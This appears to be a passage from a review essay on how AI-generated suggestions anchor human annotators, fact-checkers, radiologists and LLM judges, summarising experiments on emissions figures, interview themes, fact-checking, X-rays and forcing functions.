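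Two difficult tables seem to account for most of the mistakes. Average accuracy was 67%, so a participant misjudged about 2.3 of the seven scored figures. If the rule-breaking figure and the BlackBerry figure were each one of the seven, as seems likely, they account for 0.69 and 0.79 of those mistakes, or nearly two thirds of the total. Accuracy on the other five figures would then be about 83%. Most of the overcorrection would also have come from a single table, so the estimates for correct figures may not apply to other reports.

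The BlackBerry result also suggests that participants did not simply defer to the AI. Four in five rejected its figure, although the figure was correct and accepting it would have been easier. People who had misunderstood the rules were evidently willing to contradict the AI, so the 69% who accepted the rule-breaking figure may have believed it was right. Whatever the reason, a company that reports its emissions unclearly could benefit, because people checking its figures are more likely to accept an error in its favour.

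### How many errors the suggestions caused

The random assignment gives good evidence about what changes people's willingness to accept suggestions, such as having to type a correction. But Jacob Beck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no group that worked without suggestions, so the acceptance rates can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

The error rate without suggestions, which is missing here, probably differs a lot between kinds of error. Participants accepted 18% of the figures with altered digits. Hardly anyone reading the table unaided would write 553 for 533, so the suggestions probably caused nearly all of those errors. Participants accepted the rule-breaking figure 69% of the time, but an unaided reader could easily copy that figure from the table. If 60% did, the suggestion would account for only 9 percentage points. The suggestions may therefore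 have contributed most to the errors that participants caught most often.

The earlier annotations of the same reports can't fill the gap. Beck and Steinberg's non-experts had started from figures extracted by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and the experts saw both those figures and the non-experts' answers. If both non-experts agreed on every figure in a report and neither asked for a review, the report entered the gold standard without an expert seeing it. An error both had accepted from GPT-4 could therefore remain in the gold standard. This matters little for the planted errors, which the researchers made themselves, but some of the figures counted as correct could be wrong.

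A baseline for these ten tables would be easy to collect, because a new group could type the requested figures without seeing suggestions. At about a minute per table, 300 people would need roughly 50 hours in total.

*AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026) compared ways of doing a larger task, checking whether published research could be reproduced. People with AI assistance did no worse on most outcomes than people working without it, but they detected fewer major errors.

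## Themes suggested by a language model for interview quotes

Researchers can reasonably sort the same interview quote into different themes, whereas an emissions figure is right or wrong even when the rule that decides it is hard to apply. An experiment on themes can therefore show that suggestions changed the labels without showing that the labels got worse. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports such an experiment with 410 paid online workers.

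### Two hundred quotes and twenty themes

The quotes came from 28 group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 themes, with a definition and an example for each. One theme, "Employers", was for speakers whose workplace had influenced a decision about their health. Schroeder and colleagues sampled 200 quotes of about 600 characters each. Five workers read each quote and ticked every theme that applied, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

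Each worker saw one of four versions of the task:

- no suggestions
- a line of "Suggested tags" below the quote
- the same line with the words "Suggested tags from AI"
- the suggested themes highlighted among the options

The suggestions came from GPT-4. The researchers repeated the second version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They also ran the first two versions on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, with a codebook of 41 themes on matters such as housing and policing.

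That makes seven sets of 200 quotes. With five workers per quote and 20 quotes per worker, the design needed 350 workers, the number in Schroeder and colleagues' earlier abstract. Some tasks went to a second worker, which may explain why the full paper lists 410 workers.

### How far the labels moved

The table gives the average share of a model's suggested themes that the New York workers also chose.

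| Theme chosen by | GPT-4's themes, unaided workers | GPT-4's themes, workers who saw them | Llama's themes, workers who saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 workers | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions. Highlighting produced the highest figure for all five workers, 38%.

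Because the unaided workers labelled the same quotes, this is strong evidence that the suggestions caused the change. Majority voting did not remove the suggestions' influence, and probably magnified it. If each of five workers independently has a 45% chance of ticking a theme, the chance that at least three tick it is 41%. If a suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70%, the chance of a majority rises to 84%.

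Workers rated the suggestions 1.24 on average, on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2. Those who saw suggestions also felt they understood the task better. To check whether workers were still reading the quotes, the researchers mixed in test quotes with obvious themes. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between the versions. At least 13 of 15 earlier workers had agreed on each of the New York test quotes, so the check could not detect workers who accepted doubtful suggestions on harder quotes.

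The suggestions did not save time. Unaided workers spent 54 seconds on each New York quote, compared with 78 for those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text and 66 for those who saw them highlighted. Workers who saw suggestions had to rate them, which accounts for some of the difference. If the rating took about 12 seconds, then apart from the rating, highlighted suggestions neither saved nor added time, and text suggestions added about 12 seconds, perhaps because workers had to read the list and find the matching boxes.

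Suggestions may save more time when producing a label takes longer than ticking a box. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people marked each text's opinions about particular aspects of a subject, and suggestions cut the time per text from 35 to 24 seconds. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues had experts extract event details from text. The experts adopted the model's version 60% of the time and finished 25% faster.

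### A theme that grew from 4 quotes to 19

One of the New York codebook's three themes for personal motives is "Basing decisions on data", which covers speakers who considered data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. A majority of annotators found this theme in 4 quotes without help and in 19 with text suggestions from GPT-4.

| Quotes with the theme | Unaided majority | GPT-4 | Majority with GPT-4's suggestions |
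|---|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to get the virus | 21 | 51 | 41 or more |
| Getting back to normal | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Basing decisions on data | 4 | 18 | 19 |

The GPT-4 column is a reconstruction. The paper's appendix gives GPT-4's count for the data theme as 12, but it seems to have swapped the two models. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × quotes that both gave the theme ÷ (model's count + crowd's count)

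Schroeder and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 between GPT-4 and the crowd for this theme, but with counts of 12 for GPT-4 and 19 for the crowd, it could not exceed 24/31 = 0.77. A count of 18, which the same table implies for the other model, fits both of their scores for this theme. With that count, 4 shared quotes give 8/22 = 0.36 without suggestions, and 15 give 30/37 = 0.81 with them. The 41 in "41 or more" is the smallest count that fits the score for its theme.

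A researcher using the unaided labels would report that hardly anyone mentioned evidence as a reason. One using the assisted labels would report that people mentioned it as often as the wish to get back to normal. A health department could plan quite different campaigns from these two results. The most common motive is the same in both sets of labels, so the suggestions would distort a comparison of the less common motives but not a study of the leading motive alone.

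On this reconstruction, workers assigned the theme to four of the 19 quotes even though GPT-4 had not suggested it for them. This may be chance, or workers who had seen the theme suggested for one quote may have started interpreting it more broadly in others. If so, a suggestion can spread to similar items through the annotator, without any graph.

### Did the suggestions help people follow the codebook?

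The shift towards the model, which Schroeder and colleagues describe as a risk, could also be an improvement. Agreement among unaided workers was low to medium even before the main experiment, so the themes most of them chose are a doubtful standard. Workers had to spend at least three minutes reading the codebook and could then open a definition by hovering over a theme, while GPT-4 received every definition with each quote. Its suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they had forgotten or misunderstood.

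Two of the definitions support this reading. "Reducing barriers" is defined as the speaker mentioning a barrier or struggle in carrying out a health decision, and the example is someone whose doctor did not listen. The name suggests something helpful, though, and the theme appeared under a question about the positive roles of community organisations. "Incentives" includes masks and hand sanitiser from a local group, which few people would call incentives. The unaided majority assigned "Reducing barriers" to 6 quotes and "Incentives" to 4. By the same reconstruction, GPT-4 assigned them to about 32 and 23, including all the quotes the majority had chosen. The workers may have followed the names and GPT-4 the definitions. If so, many of the added labels were right under the codebook as written, though its definitions may not match what its authors meant.

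For "Health Education & Support", by contrast, the unaided majority found the theme in 13 quotes and GPT-4 found it in about 28, but only about 4 quotes were in both sets. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been measuring a different concept, and the small overlap shows that it wasn't just applying the same one more broadly. After people saw GPT-4's suggestions, its F1 on this theme rose from 0.20 to 0.76, so they had largely adopted its interpretation.

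Averaged over all 20 themes, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels that people had made with its help. Llama's likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The parser experiments also showed this kind of inflation, but their judges could say which analysis was better. Nobody judged the labels here, so the rise could be partly inflation and partly a real improvement in the labels.

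Scoring each model against the labels made with the other's help, as Berzak's team did with the two parsers, would show how much of the rise comes from having supplied the suggestions. The rest of the rise would be harder to interpret. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than with the unaided crowd, and *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found the same pattern among other generative models. This may be because models follow the codebook better than people do, or because they share a bias.

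GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now several generations old, and results from newer models strengthen the case for suggestions. Nakamura and colleagues also compared their models with three doctoral students in political science and 165 crowd workers, on tasks from 14 published studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the students much less. Suggestions from such a model might well bring a crowd closer to trained coders. But no annotator in the study was shown a model's suggestions, and each task was a single yes/no question, which is easier than choosing among 20 themes. A language model had also helped to write most of the codebooks, though the main results held for three studies tested with their original, more detailed codebooks.

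A model can find labels that people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators first judged the texts on their own and sometimes missed attributes that the model identified. One was the label "vegetarian" for an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian".

Expert labels would show whether the added themes fit the codebook, at least for the clearer quotes. Some of these labels may already exist, because the community workers who wrote the New York codebook also used it to label quotes from the conversations. If they labeled the 15 or so quotes to which "Basing decisions on data" was added, a researcher could check within an hour whether they applied the theme to those quotes too. Experts may also disagree on difficult quotes, as Nakamura's experts did on the political texts that the models labeled differently.

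New readers could compare the unaided and assisted themes for each disputed quote, with the definitions at hand but without knowing which set was which. If they usually preferred the assisted themes, the suggestions had helped, and if they usually preferred the unaided ones, the suggestions had caused errors. If they had no preference, both sets would be defensible, and GPT-4's suggestions would have determined which of two acceptable findings the study reported. The readers should compare the two sets rather than judge one theme at a time, because people who are asked whether a single label fits accept too many plausible ones, as ImageNet's workers did with dog breeds.

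### Analysts who start from a model's list

In the New York experiment the themes already existed, but analysts often have to draw up the list themselves. In a 2024 study led by Alexander Choi, analysts who saw a model's topic list produced different lists from those who did not. The model's help made the work faster, but its topics tended to miss points that depended on the context of particular documents.

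Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted that design for Missouri school principals' written plans of their goals for the year. Six analysts read the same 11 plans. One pair worked unaided, another first saw a list of eight topics from a language model, and a third saw the list with a warning about anchoring.

| | Topics the pair listed | Topics also on the model's list |
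|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 15 | 4 |
| With the model's list | 8 | 3 |
| With the list and a warning | 11 | 7 |

The pairs with the model's list found fewer and broader topics than the unaided pair. The difference in how well their topics matched the model's is less clear. Akter and colleagues note that the share of matching topics rose from 27% for the unaided pair to 38% and 64% for the others, but the pair with the list and no warning had one fewer matching topic than the unaided pair. Its share was higher only because its own list was so short. With two people in each condition, all of these differences could come from the people themselves.

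All six analysts recovered much of the detail in an hour-long discussion. They agreed on 13 topics, including five that the model had missed, such as attendance and classroom environment. They dropped two of the model's topics, "Education" and "School Improvement Planning", as too broad to be useful. If everyone had started from the model's list, the team might not have come to the meeting with the five missing topics.

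In the second stage, the analysts assigned the 13 topics to paragraphs in 12 new plans, and each analyst worked in all three conditions. Their agreement with the model rose from 55% unaided to 73% with suggestions and 71% with the warning. Agreement between analysts, measured as Cohen's κ, rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.71 with suggestions and 0.69 with the warning. So people who analyse documents carefully also move towards a model's labels, though the measures differ too much to tell whether the analysts moved less than the crowd workers.

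Even so, Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts used any topic, and concluded that the analysts were not relying on the model too much. The two results are compatible, since people can attach a topic to different paragraphs without using it more often overall. The study was also small, so only large changes would have counted as significant. For "Attendance", which unaided analysts assigned to about 31% of paragraphs, the change would have needed to exceed roughly 13 percentage points. The rise in "Basing decisions on data" from 4 to 19 quotes was only 7.5 points.

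### When disagreement is part of the data

Not all research aims for agreement among annotators. Two readers may see different things in an account of why someone refused a vaccine, and some traditions of interview research value those differences. People's judgements of whether a remark is hateful also depend on who they are, so a dataset that records only one view leaves out the others. Suggestions can reduce this variety even when every resulting label is defensible.

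Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, studied this with online comments about the housing market. Annotators labelled how worried each commenter was and what they blamed for high prices. They labelled one set of comments unaided, then corrected a language model's labels on another. Agreement was much higher on the second set, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not change similarly between the sets, so differences between the comments probably don't explain the shift. Practice might explain part of it, because everyone worked unaided first. A third set without suggestions would show whether agreement fell again.

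High agreement can also lead researchers to choose the procedure that influences annotators more. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels, but went back to showing them for the remaining 160 texts, presumably because agreement was lower when the labels were hidden. The annotators had no definitions of the emotions, so low agreement may have been the accurate result.

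Annotators who agree more don't always give up their own views. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark where events in ambiguous videos began and ended, and label them with terms such as "normal" or "abnormal". Pre-annotations cut the average time by 23% and made people more consistent with each other, but their answers stayed about as close to a human consensus as before. The researchers think the suggestions mainly standardised the boundaries. This is harmless when one annotator starts an event half a second before another for no particular reason. But an average over all the answers could hide a change in the few cases where "abnormal" was a matter of opinion.

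Researchers who analyse their own interviews may be harder to influence than hired annotators. The three coders in *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) treated a model's themes as provisional and often rewrote or deleted them. One rejected "Professional (dis)engagement" because the participant was still committed to the job, and described their approach as "upholding human codes over AI codes". These are good signs, but they cover only the disagreements with the model that the coders noticed. Levy's medical annotators also believed they were checking carefully while they missed more of the unmarked terms. The coders would need a colleague to analyse some of the same interviews without the model's themes to find out what those themes had led them to miss.

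## When and how the machine's answer is shown

Schroeder and colleagues varied how suggested themes appeared on the screen. Other researchers have varied the presentation more, by hiding the machine's verdict, delaying it, or first asking people for their own answer. Most of these experiments concern fact-checking or diagnosis, but the task resembles an annotator's because people judge an item that a machine has already judged.

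### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), paid online raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and given a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the same verdict.

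The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and unaided raters on 75.1%. The main comparison therefore used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where it was correct only 60.5% of the time. Ten groups of about 72 people rated these sentences. Nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw none.

| Raters' accuracy | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
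|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shown | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

The scoring allowed only two labels, accurate and inaccurate, so when a rater and the fact-checker were both wrong about an item, they had nearly always given it the same label. Unaided raters gave that wrong label 38.5% of the time. The rate was about 55% when raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, so showing these caused roughly 16 percentage points of error. It was 36% when raters saw only the evidence, which is no worse than with no help.

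There is strong statistical evidence that the fuller display did harm. The overall gain from showing evidence alone is less certain, because it was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons and was only narrowly significant. Two other displays, search results without selected quotations and a pair of opposing arguments, neither helped nor hurt. The opposing arguments were twice as long as any other display, and raters may have skipped them.

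Sometimes it is better to show the verdict. If the accuracy rates in the table held for other sentences, showing it would give better results than evidence alone whenever the fact-checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues did find that some of the fuller displays worked better on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident.

All of the displays made raters slower. Raters still followed wrong verdicts when offered a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. That bonus was far larger than the one in the emissions experiment, so the earlier bonus's small size may not be the only reason it had no clear effect.

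Evidence also stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round, more experienced raters got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right unaided, but the full display with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

### Why errors in these ratings matter

Developers use ratings like these to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters score highly. If raters pass a false sentence because the fact-checker passed it, training rewards the model for writing more sentences like it. If the developer then tests the model with ratings made the same way, the same mistake by raters raises the model's score.

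The risk is greater when the assistant and the model under test are related. DeepMind built its fact-checker from a version of Gemini, so the fact-checker may miss the kinds of falsehood that Gemini tends to write. In the parser experiments, each parser similarly scored better on a gold standard made from its own output.

### Whether people look at the evidence

Showing evidence helps only if people read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and its certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation, and all could click to open two passages of evidence. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they had an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this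 study, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none.

In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources much less often, 22% to 28% of the time. But Warren's participants had up to five minutes for each of only eight claims. Someone who labels a customer message every nine seconds would probably click less often. Levy's medical annotators accepted "persistence" for a cough even though its definition was one click away.

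Explanations can make people agree more with the machine's answer without making them more accurate. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's explanations for its labels agreed more with those labels and with each other.

Some labelling tools could show evidence without suggesting a label. For emissions figures, a tool could highlight the relevant table row and the rule that applies, and leave the annotator to read off the number. For a photograph of a terrier, it could show reference pictures of three similar breeds. This is harder in grammatical annotation, where most of the evidence is the sentence itself.

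### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of an AI's reading affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's reading from the start. The other eight recorded their own reading first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers. The gold standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

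| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI's flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their final answers therefore show roughly how the other group would have done without the AI. If we use them as a baseline, seeing the AI's answer at once raised accuracy by two points where the AI was right and lowered it by four where the AI was wrong. With so few radiologists, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

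The threshold for the AI's flags provides a better test of its influence. A red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that level should be nearly equally likely to be real. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately marked 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 percentage points. For radiologists who gave their own answer first, the gap was 15 points. The triangle therefore seems to have added about 13 points to the gap.

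The accuracy scores are of little use for judging either method, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who marked nothing on any X-ray would have scored 93%, higher than both groups.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Answering first took no extra time, perhaps because the radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once still examined the whole image. In labelling, the difference can be larger. When *Divide, Cache, Conquer* hid the model's emotion labels, annotation took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly, so time was probably the main reason it went back to showing them.

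Radiologists who answered first also felt that the AI slowed them down. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the group that saw the AI at once. They were also less likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. When they saw something critical that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group.

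People who answer before seeing the machine's suggestion can still change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's number, whether or not that improved their answer, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. Shifting a percentage slightly is probably easier than reversing a yes or no. Moving halfway is sensible for someone who thinks the two estimates are equally good, so the movement alone isn't evidence of bias.

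### Making people think before they see advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing functions. One required people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, one made them click a button to see it, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see what was missing.

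| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing functions reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people still did far worse on those questions than people without an AI. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often unaided people picked the AI's wrong ingredient, but it was at most 51% of the time, since they were right 49% of the time. Showing the advice at once therefore caused at least 13 percentage points of the 64%.

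Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed right advice less often. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people chose the right ingredient if they saw the advice at once, compared with about 67% with a forcing function. That five-point loss applied to three quarters of the questions, so it nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the rest. A forcing function therefore makes most sense when accepting a wrong suggestion is worse than rejecting a right one, or when many suggestions are wrong.

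People found the forcing functions significantly more complex, but the differences in preference and trust could be due to chance. The experimenters did not report how long people took with each design. The study averaged 15 minutes for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds each, so a 30-second wait is a large addition. For someone sorting customer messages at nine seconds each, it would more than quadruple the time per message.

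Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. This is true of the complete answer, which included the best replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% for the others.

Forcing functions don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

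### Keeping the two answers apart

A project can also hide the machine's answer from the annotator. In *WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo, one annotator per language labeled the texts, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where a model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood. This keeps the model from influencing the first label, though *WhoSaidIt* does not test the procedure against others.

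Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar rule on ten existing datasets, mostly from medicine and online content checking. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers applied this rule to answers people had given without advice, and compared the results with the answers of people who had received advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

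But when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. The rule counts the AI's answer as a vote, and people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, no one else checks the case. Collecting answers separately prevents anchoring, but the finished labels can still contain more of the AI's errors than labels made by people alone. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people with advice too often ignored its correct answers.

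The rule makes annotation expensive. Berger and colleagues needed a second person in about a third of cases, so each item takes 1.33 answers from scratch on average. Using the costs from Nathan Beck's image experiment, those answers cost 4 units per item, compared with 1.4 for checking suggestions that are right 80% of the time.

### Can a model do the checking?

Developers increasingly use language models to score or check the output of other models. An earlier answer can influence the judging model too, even though it doesn't get tired or try to avoid extra typing, which Jacob Beck and colleagues suspect people do.

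In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a "prior score", which was random and always below 4 but presented as genuine. Seven of the eight models lowered their ratings, by between 0.03 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.71 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points as a result. These models are well behind the current ones, which may behave differently.

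This may not be anchoring in the strict sense. For one story, GPT-4.1 lowered its score about as much after a prior score of 1.0 as after one of 3.9, so it seems to have reacted to the earlier failure rather than to the number itself. But for one summary, its scores rose and fell with the prior score. Testing random prior scores above 4 would help to separate the two explanations. A low score from an earlier judge also normally carries some information, and the models had no way to detect that these scores were random.

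The same paper includes a test much closer to annotation. An older model had sorted 441 items from a company's messaging campaigns into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then labelled the items again, with and without a wrong label in its prompt.

| GPT-4.1 chose the wrong label in question | Label hidden | Label shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model's own error (222 items) | 66% | 82% | 16 points |
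| Wrong label picked at random (219 items) | 11% | 19% | 7 points |

Deference to the older model's label explains only 16 points of GPT-4.1's 82% undercorrection rate. The baseline shows that GPT-4.1 would have made 66% of the older model's errors even with the label hidden. Without the label, it corrected only 22% of those errors and mislabelled 24% of the items that the older model had got right. Relabelling all 441 items this way would have left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 49%.

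Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier information prevented random wrong labels from lowering its accuracy, but did not reduce the effect on numerical scores. Requiring step-by-step reasoning made that effect larger. The simplest remedy is to leave the earlier answer out of the prompt. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a new request can leave out everything from the last one.

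Errors that models share are harder to remove. Yu, Li and Zuccon (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models consistently gave high relevance scores to passages that didn't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. A majority vote among models helps somewhat. Nakamura and colleagues found that it raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about as much as a majority vote among human coders did. But they warn that a majority can overrule a defensible minority reading.

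DeepMind's results support replacing people on some items but not on others. When the fact-checker decided the sentences it was confident about and unaided people decided the remaining 15%, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Accuracy reached 91.3% when those people saw evidence, but some of them had already practised the task, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the benefit might be smaller on new sentences. To choose a cut-off for a new task, a project needs correct labels for a sample of items, including some the model is confident about. As with IBM's readiness checks, the people who make those labels shouldn't see the model's answers first.
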